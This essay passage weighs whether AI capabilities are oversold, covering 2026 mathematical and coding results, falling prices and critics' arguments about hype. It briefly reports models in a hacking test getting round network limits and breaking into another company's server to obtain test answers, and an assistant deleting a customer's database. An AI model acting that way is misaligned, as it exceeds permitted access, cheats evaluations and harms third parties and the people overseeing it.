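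On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 major open problems, so it produced results on about 9 percent of them, compared with 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, supplied complete Lean proofs for 42 percent, and withdrew three within days. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the full cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000, still a small fraction of a mathematician's annual salary.

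Engineers have reported comparable feats with very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, into the programming language Rust. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the lead engineer estimated the work would otherwise have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic owns Bun and Microsoft owns GitHub, so neither account is disinterested. However, programmers use both products every day and would notice if they stopped working.

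### Falling prices

Altman's estimate that costs fall tenfold each year was, if anything, too cautious. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

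If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling, a company can announce a feat too expensive for ordinary customers and reasonably expect to sell it to them soon. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to about 5-fold a year two years later, so the final price cuts needed to reach a mass market may take longer than they would at the headline rate.

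The economist Nils Lehr commented under the article that prices may be falling partly because investors are covering the companies' losses. That doesn't fit Anthropic well, since its customers pay far more than it costs to compute their answers. OpenAI's losses are much heavier, so the objection may apply more to it.

*The Price of Progress*, an MIT study, estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but an earlier version also found that the price of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. The newest models still need a great deal of computing to reach the best scores.

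Another commenter, Mira, made what I think is the more damaging point for anyone buying work and not test scores.

A benchmark price leaves out retries, checking software and the person who approves the result before anyone relies on it. Suppose a job costs $10 in computing and $30 in a colleague's time to check it. If the price of computing falls 13-fold, the total drops from $40 to about $30.77, a saving of 23 percent. Nobody has measured the full cost as carefully as the benchmark price.

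### People keep paying

Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled, and that OpenAI's spending on coding agents for its own staff has risen sharply. Promoters reasonably argue that so many people wouldn't keep buying something that didn't work.

Clark Stanley's customers kept buying his snake oil liniment. Sales are good evidence that a product works only if buyers can tell when it fails. Revenue totals for language models combine payments from software firms, which run the generated code and can see when it fails, with payments from subscribers who renew because the chatbot is pleasant.

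### Whether the promoters believe it

Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while only 5 percent of American workers thought the same of their own work.

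The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but differed on how much time it saves. Among the staff, 59 percent said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), Anthropic's economic model projects US growth of 5.4 percent in 2030 from the median American's answers and 17.1 percent from the median employee's. An economy growing at 17.1 percent a year doubles in a little over four years, compared with 13 years at 5.4 percent.

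Anthropic's staff also act as if they believe the large claims. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that the same employees produced more after they adopted the new tools.

This evidence makes deliberate fraud an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's claims, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. People who expect little from AI seldom apply to work at Anthropic, and its employees own shares in the company and spend their days on tasks that suit the models unusually well. They may know something the public doesn't, or they may be generalising from an unusual workplace, and the survey results can't show which. Their claims could also be sincere and still be hype, since honest enthusiasts can overstate the evidence as much as salesmen do.

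Companies have also claimed less than they could have. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress from AI, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A lab whose rivals talk about AI that builds better AI gains little by admitting this, so the admission deserves some weight. But Google earns most of its money from advertising and depends less than Anthropic does on such claims about AI. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either much changed in a few weeks or the two statements are based on different measures.

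Anthropic is similarly cautious in places. Its *Scenarios for our Economic Future* opens with "We don't know yet how AI will reshape the economy", and the scenarios range from business as usual to growth faster than any in history. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei has warned that unemployment could reach 20 percent within five years, but HCAMag's *Is AI going to lead to 20% unemployment* reports that another co-founder disagrees.

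### Where the evidence stops

The great successes of 2026 all involved work that a machine could check. Lean rejects a bad proof, and an engineer who translates a program can run the old and new versions side by side. If a model solves 9 percent of hard problems, an owner with a reliable checker can throw away the 91 failures in every 100 and publish nine discoveries. A user without a checker has 100 confident answers and no way to tell which nine are right. The model is equally able in both cases, so the proofs are excellent evidence of ability but very little evidence about whether to believe a chatbot's advice on a tenancy dispute, where errors remain common enough to matter.

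Ordinary office work mostly lacks such a checker. In November 2026 Epoch AI used tasks from its own work to test six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They call human attention the bottleneck, and making the agents faster doesn't remove it.

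The mathematics has not yet changed the economy either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the October results historic and said he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. Rumours spread in September that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes equations outright, which would have meant understanding turbulence, but a physics blog carried by Planet Musings explained that it had not. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the technology as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

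The first two of Altman's three observations have held up well. The third, that value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises, has much less evidence behind it, because in 2026 models' mathematical ability rose about as sharply as anyone had forecast and the practical returns are still to come. Amodei's essay fits the year better. He expected slow experiments, missing data and human institutions to hold back even a "country of geniuses", and a promoter who accepts these limits has to allow for years between a mathematical proof and a change in anyone's working life.

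## The case that language models are oversold

The best-known critics of AI marketing disagree about what the sellers exaggerate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that sellers use the word "AI" both for tools that work and for tools that can't. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think the word was a sales pitch from the start and that language models understand nothing. Bergstrom and West, along with three philosophers from Glasgow, object that the models produce text with no regard for whether it is true. The proofs of 2026 are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection but harder to reconcile with the others.

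### Snake oil and prediction

In 2019 Narayanan gave a talk called "How to recognize AI snake oil". According to TIME, people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, and he began writing on the subject with Kapoor, then his PhD student. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask readers to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. People argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, some thinking of bicycles and others of trucks, and swindlers profit from the confusion. "AI" is a similar word, covering both ChatGPT and the software a bank uses to assess loan applications.

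They find most of the snake oil in what they call predictive AI, which companies and officials use to make decisions about people by forecasting how they will behave or fare. One such program estimated that an 85-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. By then she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. *A sneak peek into the book*, from their newsletter AI Snake Oil, gives broader evidence. In 2017 Princeton researchers held a contest to predict how a group of children would turn out, using more than 10,000 data points from surveys and interviews. The best AI methods barely beat a simple formula that used four facts, such as the mother's education. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, did no better than a formula using only age and number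 of past offences.

They think more computing would not help much because the missing information is not in the records. They describe three defendants with identical files: one is remorseful, one was arrested by mistake, and one wants to complete the crime. The program has to give all three the same score. People also change their behaviour when a program judges them. The designers of one American scheme for allocating kidneys planned to favour patients who would live longest after a transplant. They dropped the prediction after realising that it gave people a reason not to look after their failing kidneys.

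A program no better than a two-fact formula might still beat the tired judge or hurried recruiter it replaces, and a defender of these tools could argue that this is the fair comparison. That supports using the formula, which is free and which a defendant can check, but not paying a company for a program with more than a hundred inputs.

None of these programs is a language model, and people who cite the book's title against ChatGPT are mostly misapplying it. Narayanan and Kapoor call progress in generative AI, which produces text and images, "genuine and remarkable", but they say that as a product it is "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". They are objecting that it is being sold too early, a problem better models can fix. They come closer to calling a product built around language models snake oil when they discuss software that claims to detect AI-written essays. Narayanan told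 MIT Sloan that these detectors "just don't work" and often falsely accuse students, especially non-native English speakers.

They also doubt that AI can take over jobs that depend on a judgment about values. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that AI would deal with Facebook's hate speech and fake news. Narayanan gives a counterexample in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*. Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing napalm in Vietnam. Its staff had discussed the picture and decided to ban it, though many people, Narayanan included, assumed that a crude program had flagged it for nudity. A program that applied the staff's decision perfectly would have removed it too. Kapoor agrees that AI is already good at detecting what is in an image, so the argument leaves plenty of work for a language model, but people would still have to write the rules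 it applies.

### Why researchers, companies and journalists exaggerate

Narayanan and Kapoor think that three professions produce hype together, often without meaning to. Researchers publish hundreds of thousands of AI papers a year. Most claim an advance, and other researchers can rarely check them. *AI Snake Oil* cites a review of 400 papers from leading conferences, none of which documented its methods fully enough for an independent team to verify the results. Scientists in at least 17 other fields have made errors by misusing AI methods, partly because people who already trust AI scrutinize striking results less.

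Companies don't have to submit their claims to peer review. Investors and customers seldom inspect those claims closely, and the label "AI" helps to sell a product even when people are secretly doing the work. Newsroom budgets have shrunk, so journalists are tempted to rewrite a press release, add a quotation and publish. Kapoor complained to Princeton Engineering, in *‘AI Snake Oil’*, about news articles that describe "glorified Excel spreadsheets" and illustrate them with pictures of the Terminator.

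Buyers have a motive as well. Narayanan says that broken AI appeals to broken institutions. A personnel department with a thousand applications for one post needs to cut them to ten. He thinks many hiring tools are elaborate random number generators, but even random selection shortens the list, and using a tool gives the department an excuse for the choice.

This explains hiring software very well, since recruiters never find out how rejected candidates would have performed. It explains the language-model business less well, because programmers can test what they buy and the law protects investors. The pair's 2022 statement that "nothing stops companies" from making unsupported claims is therefore too strong. The complaint about researchers also looks dated in mathematics, where anyone with a computer can now rerun the check on a formal proof.

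### "Normal technology"

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had moved from criticizing bad products to criticizing bad forecasts. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published that April by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as "a separate species". In September they renamed their newsletter after the essay.

The new argument is that a model's capabilities take time to have effects. A company first has to turn the model into a product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change before it makes much difference. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does not speed up the later ones. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The newsletter also has an example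 from ChatGPT. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

If this is right, promoters oversell language models mainly by treating a laboratory result as if it were already an economic one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to take a disappointing model as evidence for their forecast of slow change, or a breakthrough as evidence against it, because the forecast assumes that models will keep improving. They admit that the thesis strikes many people as "almost tautological", but rapid adoption of AI by people and firms would count against it, as would the failure of some narrower predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act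 against their own interests.

In 2026 they distanced themselves further from the sceptics. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution. He complained that the public hears of rising benchmark scores and concludes that agents are about to take everyone's job. He added that the framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

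In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their November announcement of a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They also criticise people who protect existing professions from any change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They report a growing gap between how well language models do on tasks whose success is easy to verify and how well they do on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

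Critics of AI and people who expect it to keep improving both object to calling it "normal." Watters (2026) rejects the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a lecture for a series critical of AI in education. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) makes the opposite complaint. He thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can, and he has not heard a good reason why it should stop. If a model can't do some job, a company can pay to record people doing it and use the recordings in the next round of training.

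This is a serious answer to the point about open-ended tasks, since the list of things models can't do has shrunk quickly. It is a weaker answer to the point about institutions, because a hospital with a superb model still has to wait for drug trial results, however many recordings the company buys.

### "AI" as a sales word

Bender and Hanna go much further in *The AI Con* (2025). They write of technologies "sold as" AI, and their stated aim is to inhibit the next tech bubble. In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues from the term's history that John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it when they sought funding for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. By this account, they needed a name that would cover several unrelated problems, appeal to a funder, and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics.

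Bender says the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and write text. Selling them all under one name suggests that one flexible mind does everything, and someone selling a dubious hiring tool can benefit from ChatGPT's reputation. The label is valuable to companies seeking investment. Worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, and AI firms received 64 percent of the money that American start-ups raised in the first half of 2025.

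Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that advanced AI should be called "super intelligence". The new name would not change the programs, and Sinha argues that such terms distort people's understanding and misdirect both public worry and lawmaking.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bender complains that the term "artificial intelligence" is muddled. They use the complaint to sort good tools from bad, while she treats it as a reason to distrust the whole enterprise. The term's origin is weak evidence for her view. Even if McCarthy chose it to please a funder, the programs could still have come to deserve it.

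Her claim that the technologies are all separate, "purpose-built" systems is also now only partly true. It still holds for a chess program and a face matcher, but in 2026 people used Claude models to translate a large program into another computer language, to draft reports on an Ebola outbreak and to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who infers from this that Claude is a fairly general tool is not being misled by vocabulary.

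Bender also argues that the label hides human labour. Amazon's "just walk out" shops relied on workers in India to handle payments, and companies pay large numbers of people to label data and rate answers. Sellers have an obvious reason to credit the program with work that people did, and buyers paying for automation should ask about it. But hidden labour can't explain a 17-million-line proof that no mathematician knew how to write, though one mathematician did much to guide it.

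### Whether models understand

Bender's central claim is that people have to work out what a speaker was trying to convey, using what they know about the speaker and about what the speaker thinks they know, because the words alone don't contain the meaning. Readers therefore have to imagine a mind behind any text, and they do so by reflex even when a program wrote it. A language model, she says, manipulates only linguistic form, and its readers supply the meaning.

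One of Bender's examples is a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which the police denied the protesters a permit because they *feared* violence or because they *advocated* violence. A French translator needs to know whether "they" means the police or the protesters, because the French pronouns differ. Bender accepts that a program can often guess from patterns in text, but says that solving the problem in general takes understanding and knowledge of the world.

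In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch words together by probability. Sam Altman replied on Twitter, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which Bender takes as an attempt to defuse the criticism. His joke proves nothing about brains, but it raises the question of what "understanding" adds if pattern-finding can get the same results. By about 2020, language models were resolving most Winograd-style sentences correctly. If a program's lack of understanding no longer predicts which sentences it gets wrong, knowing about that lack is of little use to a buyer.

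Machine-checked proofs are the strongest reply to Bender's argument. The proof checker Lean understands nothing. It manipulates form according to fixed rules, and mathematicians trust it for that reason. A proof it accepts is correct whether a person or a program wrote it. One can therefore accept Bender's premise that language models manipulate form without understanding and still reject the conclusion that their output is an illusion, at least in mathematics and much of programming, where a mechanical test can show that the work is right.

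Her argument is stronger when the answer depends on facts outside the text. Whether a tenant has to leave by Friday depends on what the landlord sent and what the local court has decided. A program can look these things up, but if it doesn't, it can still write a paragraph that reads as if it had.

Bender's most useful point for a buyer, which doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, is that companies infer general "capabilities" from scores on a limited set of test questions. She cites a 2022 survey by Deborah Raji and others of documented AI failures, which found that most writing on AI, including proposals to regulate it, assumes that the products work. Some of the products in the survey were built for impossible tasks, some had faulty engineering and some broke down in ordinary use. These failures do more damage when the seller has overstated what the product does, because the customer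 isn't watching for them.

### Indifference to truth

Bergstrom and West contrast language models with Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who is factual, logical and bad at small talk. Language models are nearly the opposite. Bergstrom and West credit them with a superhuman talent for bullshit because the models have trained on the jargon of many professions. No person could fake their way through every professional conference, but ChatGPT could perhaps persuade a roomful of surgeons that it was a radiologist, since the people least able to check an answer are the most likely to believe it.

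In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit is said without concern for its truth, while "hard" bullshit is also meant to mislead listeners about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT clearly produces the soft kind, and may produce the hard kind if a program that imitates a human speaker can count as intending to mislead in this way.

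Like Bergstrom and West, they reject the word "hallucination", and they add that customers and lawmakers who hear it may expect a patch for the fault. They argue that there is no separate fault to patch, because the same process produces both true and false sentences.

That last step proves less than it seems to. A weather forecaster's right and wrong forecasts also come from one process, and people judge the forecaster by how often the forecasts are right. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that has to pass tests, and this rewards correct answers. Bergstrom and West's statement that these machines can't "think through problems logically" is hard to defend after the proofs of 2026. The charge of indifference to truth still fits subjects in which nobody scored the answers during training and few readers can check them afterwards.

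Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *The BS-meter*, tried to measure bullshit. They collected 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature* and asked ChatGPT to write an article under each title, following the journal's instructions to authors. ChatGPT's articles included tables of invented data. The researchers then trained software to tell the two sets apart, and found that it also picked up features of political speech and of what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs". But anyone asked to write up research that never took place can only refuse or invent, and the experiment shows that the 2024 version of ChatGPT they used did not refuse. The software may mostly have learned to recognize ChatGPT's prose, which is also the problem with the cheating detectors.

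### Why the product talks

Trevisan and colleagues are more persuasive about design. They divide a chatbot into the underlying language model and a layer of hidden instructions, tuning and filters that makes it converse as a character. The first three versions of OpenAI's GPT attracted little public attention, but ChatGPT, which put such a layer over a similar model, was a sensation. They write that the use of "I" is "only a convention" of this layer, and that the company could easily have done it differently. They borrow an idea from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who imagined every answer opening with a phrase like "given the statistical distribution of words".

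Bender likewise holds that taking turns and speaking in the first person strengthen the illusion of a mind and give the user little information about what the program can do. Bergstrom and West also point to the confident tone, which stays the same when the answer is wrong. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues for other forms, including tools that don't converse and AI built into other software. Narayanan's favourite example of good AI is one such built-in tool, the spellchecker, which once seemed an intractable problem and which people now take for granted.

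OpenAI has commercial reasons to present ChatGPT as a companion rather than a software component. People pay $20 a month for something they talk to every day, and advertisers want to reach them there. But the chat window also lets people who can't program do things on a computer that used to require a programmer. The layer that makes the model call itself "I" also makes it follow instructions, so presentation can't explain all of ChatGPT's success.

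Shanahan's preface probably wouldn't do much good either. ChatGPT has long carried a warning that it can make mistakes, but the warning is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. It would be far more useful if the program sounded less certain when it was less likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to the usual scoring, which rewards a guess over "I don't know". That scoring also explains why companies have been slow to make their programs do this.

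### How often models are wrong

In 2025, OpenAI illustrated that explanation with two of its own small models, which had taken SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without searching the web.

| Out of 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined to answer | 1 | 52 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, which counts only right answers, o4-mini beats the more cautious model by two points. If each wrong answer loses a third of a point, o4-mini scores −1 and the more cautious model about 13. One training choice removed about two-thirds of the false statements while losing almost no true ones, so companies can change a good part of the "indifference to truth". When the more cautious model did answer, it was still wrong 54 percent of the time. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because OpenAI picked questions that an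 earlier model tended to get wrong, and both models are now old.

No single error rate describes the models of December 2026. OpenAI withdrew under 1 percent of the mathematical results in its October batch. That figure is a minimum, since fewer than half of the results had complete machine-checked proofs. By contrast, reviewers rejected the research papers that Kapoor and colleagues' agents wrote, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for office work. Not all of these failures are false statements. Rabanser and colleagues did find that newer models are better at judging their own chance of success, an ability they need to decline the right questions.

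Buyers' tolerance for errors depends on whether they can catch them in time. Narayanan told MIT Sloan that agents sold for online shopping were "pretty much dead on arrival" because they lack the reliability users expect. Programmers pay heavily for coding agents because they can discard code that fails, but a shopper whose agent has bought the wrong flight has already paid for it.

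## The case that hype serves power, and that warnings of danger are part of it

Narayanan, Bender and Bergstrom disagree about much, but they all judge the companies' claims by whether they are true. Some social scientists think this is the wrong test. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) ask in *Deconstructing AI Hype* what hype does for the industry, and their objections would apply even if every promise came true.

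### What hype does, true or not

Chowdhary and colleagues at the University of Michigan describe AI hype as speculative stories in which AI is transformative, inevitable and urgently needed. They argue that these stories "entrench" the industry, as AI firms gather power and resources, their products spread quickly through one sector after another, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes.

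An invented case shows how this could happen without any false statements. A hospital board is deciding whether to buy software that sorts emergency patients. If the board believes AI will transform medicine, the price looks small. If it believes every hospital will end up with such software, voting no looks pointless, and if it believes time is short, it skips the trial. The software may turn out to be excellent, but the board has still given a supplier control over part of its emergency department without anyone asking the nurses or the patients.

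Chowdhary and colleagues recommend "contestation" of hype instead of the usual remedy, literacy, in which people learn what AI can and can't do. Their playbook of tactics, illustrated with current movements against the industry, aims first to undermine the legitimacy of the people who spread hype. A campaigner following this advice might respond to a chief executive's forecast by asking why the seller should be making forecasts at all, rather than by citing a failure rate as a fact-checker would. The second aim is to build enough collective power to steer AI in a different direction. In the hospital, that could mean nurses bargaining over the software as well as seeing through the sales talk.

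Some critics with a similar view of hype still support teaching people about it. Human-IST's *How can society establish hype literacy?* (2025) summarises an essay by Jascha Bareis and Andreu Belsunces, who call hype a deliberate project that often benefits elites but want people to learn to recognise it. The disagreement is about whether people are held back more by a lack of knowledge or a lack of power. Knowing that a claim is exaggerated doesn't help an employee whose manager has already signed the contract, but a well-organised campaign with its facts wrong may target the wrong product.

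Challenging an AI system is also slow. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people have done so, found that institutions often begin by denying the harm or obscuring who is responsible. Some that lose in court or promise reform then delay the changes or make only some of them. The study recommends treating enforcement as a separate stage of a challenge, and warns that a purely technical debate lets the institution set the terms. It also recommends documenting the harm systematically, so accuracy still matters. For example, a campaign that accuses a hiring program of rejecting disabled applicants has to be right about it.

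Chowdhary and colleagues' argument also depends on hype being a large part of why AI spreads. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage and can leave at short notice. If programmers would buy coding agents without any talk of transformation, discrediting that talk won't do much to stop them. Blix and Glimmer make a similar complaint from the left in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They write that people are losing visas because AI tools flagged them and that an AI jobs crisis is unfolding, and they think calling AI a scam is a dangerously inadequate response.

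Hype matters most when people can act on a promise before anyone tests it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that technology magnates use AI to justify breaking up parts of the US government, redesigning jobs and redirecting energy supplies. An agency can dismiss staff on the promise that AI will soon do their work, and those people lose their jobs even if AI never does it.

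### Promises too distant to check

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype, he writes, creates the impression that an opportunity is about to pass, and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can verify the promise now, and it can attract money and attention for much longer.

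He attributes its staying power to open questions. People disagree about what artificial general intelligence is, what they would use it for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth. Its effects on government, the economy, international relations and human survival are also uncertain. This vagueness helps promoters because investors with different hopes can back the same project. A new form of insulin, by contrast, has one job, and its promise fails if it can't do that job. The makers of a vague technology can redefine the promise, as OpenAI reportedly did when it agreed with Microsoft on a definition of AGI based on profits.

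Belsunces Gonçalves thinks venture capital encourages hype. Its investors bet on young companies with no profits and on technologies that do not exist yet, hoping that a few of the companies will grow enormously. Investors who fund work on AI safety or biosecurity can also present themselves as guardians of humanity's future, which makes extreme risk-taking look like a duty.

His description fits some claims much better than others. Altman predicted in 2025 that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, which anyone could check within 18 months. Predictions of "civilisational transformation" have no such date. But a claim that nobody can check yet may still be true, and Belsunces Gonçalves's own claim that AGI is not technically feasible is no easier to verify today than the promise he is criticising.

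### Words with two meanings

Individual words, like forecasts, can be usefully vague. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, by the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, examines technical terms that also have a richer everyday meaning. Polysemy means one word has several related senses, which is normal and mostly harmless. It becomes "strategic" when speakers benefit from different audiences hearing different things. The three authors coin the term "glosslighting" for using a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning, then retreating to the narrow definition when somebody objects.

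| Word | What most people hear | What researchers can say they meant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the final answer |
| Agent | Someone who decides and acts independently | A program that turns inputs into actions, often by calling a model in a loop |
| Alignment | Moral harmony with human values | Training towards a measurable stand-in, such as people's ratings of answers |
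| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | Reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model can't recover from its training data |

The use of the word "reasoning" shows how the caveats get lost. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method of having a model write out its steps, left open whether the program was "actually 'reasoning'", but the title of their paper says the method "Elicits Reasoning". The reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 then presented the method as a way to improve "reasoning capabilities".

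LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers responsible for deception even when they don't intend it, because the misunderstanding is foreseeable. They don't think a footnote or quotation marks excuse the researchers. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same complaint about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they use a meaningless name such as G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

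A technical term does harm when its everyday meaning misleads people. "Reasoning" is less misleading than it was, since a buyer who expects a reasoning model to work through a hard proof may now get a correct one. "Agent" is still a problem because people hold human agents responsible for what they do. When Replit's assistant deleted a customer's database, talk of what the agent did could draw attention away from the company that built it. "Alignment" is also a problem because a company can report a good score on a narrow test and let the public take it as a moral assurance. McDermott's proposal to use meaningless labels such as G0034 would go too far outside the laboratory, because newspaper readers would learn less about AI than they do now.

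LaCroix and colleagues add that the same vocabulary inflates both hopes and fears. Someone who takes "agent" literally can picture a tireless servant or an enemy with plans of its own. They conclude that the "end-goal" in both cases is to generate hype and accumulate capital. But they have just argued that no one need intend any of this, and companies may profit from fear without setting out to spread it, so their evidence can't establish an end-goal.

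### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel calls the profitable kind of fear "criti-hype". According to Vice, he set out the idea in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He mainly targeted critics outside the companies, such as academics and journalists. For instance, they took it on trust that social media firms could steer people's behaviour, and so repeated an advertising boast as a warning. Their warnings supported the companies' claims of power and brought the critics readers and research grants.

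The same charge has since been made against people inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could well escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, publicly agreed and put the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years. TechCentral's *'There are no adults in the room'* (2026) reported that safety researchers were also leaving Google DeepMind with similar warnings. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's message reached more than 100 million accounts on X, and senators as politically far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz responded.

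Richard Seymour replied about a week later in Jacobin with *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), also published as *The extinction pitch*. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but asks why people who believe this would go on building AI. His answer is that "The risk is the justification." If someone is bound to build a dangerous technology, the reasoning goes, conscientious people had better build it first, and they will need a great deal of money. He adds that the talk of doom had not hurt valuations, and that Anthropic was reportedly worth $965 billion.

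Seymour also attacks the theory behind the warnings. He writes that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers, he says, describe it as having goals because this helps them predict what it will do, but they then treat those goals as real causes that could lead the model to want further things, such as not being switched off. In his view, criti-hype exploits this mistake.

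Seymour's example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models inferred that a server at another company, Hugging Face, held the answers. They got round the limits on their network access and broke in. Seymour writes that "Nothing went rogue", since the models had been set up to hack, and he blames OpenAI for sloppy controls.

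The thermostat argument is weaker than it looks. A chess program doesn't want anything either, but a player who predicts that it will protect its queen will usually be right, and will still lose to it. The models at OpenAI got past a restriction meant to stop them, even if they wanted nothing. The people warning of danger also fear sloppy controls. Seymour's point about scale is stronger, because breaking in to cheat on a test is very far from ending humanity, and it takes a long argument to connect the two.

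In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), first published on the site of the British campaign Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers like 10 percent without asking where they come from, and give AI companies publicity that other firms would pay dearly for. He suspects that some calls for regulation are attempts at regulatory capture, in which a large firm backs rules that burden its smaller rivals more than itself. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) likewise argues that the companies have fuelled a moral panic that diverts attention from real harms and makes AI look like one coherent thing.

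Jones nevertheless calls the danger of rogue AI building bioweapons serious, and complains that exaggeration makes people stop listening. These writers mostly assume an answer to the empirical question of how much extinction talk distracts from ordinary harms. Some readers have drawn radical conclusions from the same warnings, which suggests that the warnings are flawed as advertising. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published eight days before Seymour's essay, Garrison Lovely treats the risks as real and argues that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. An article in Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine, is titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

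### When danger sells

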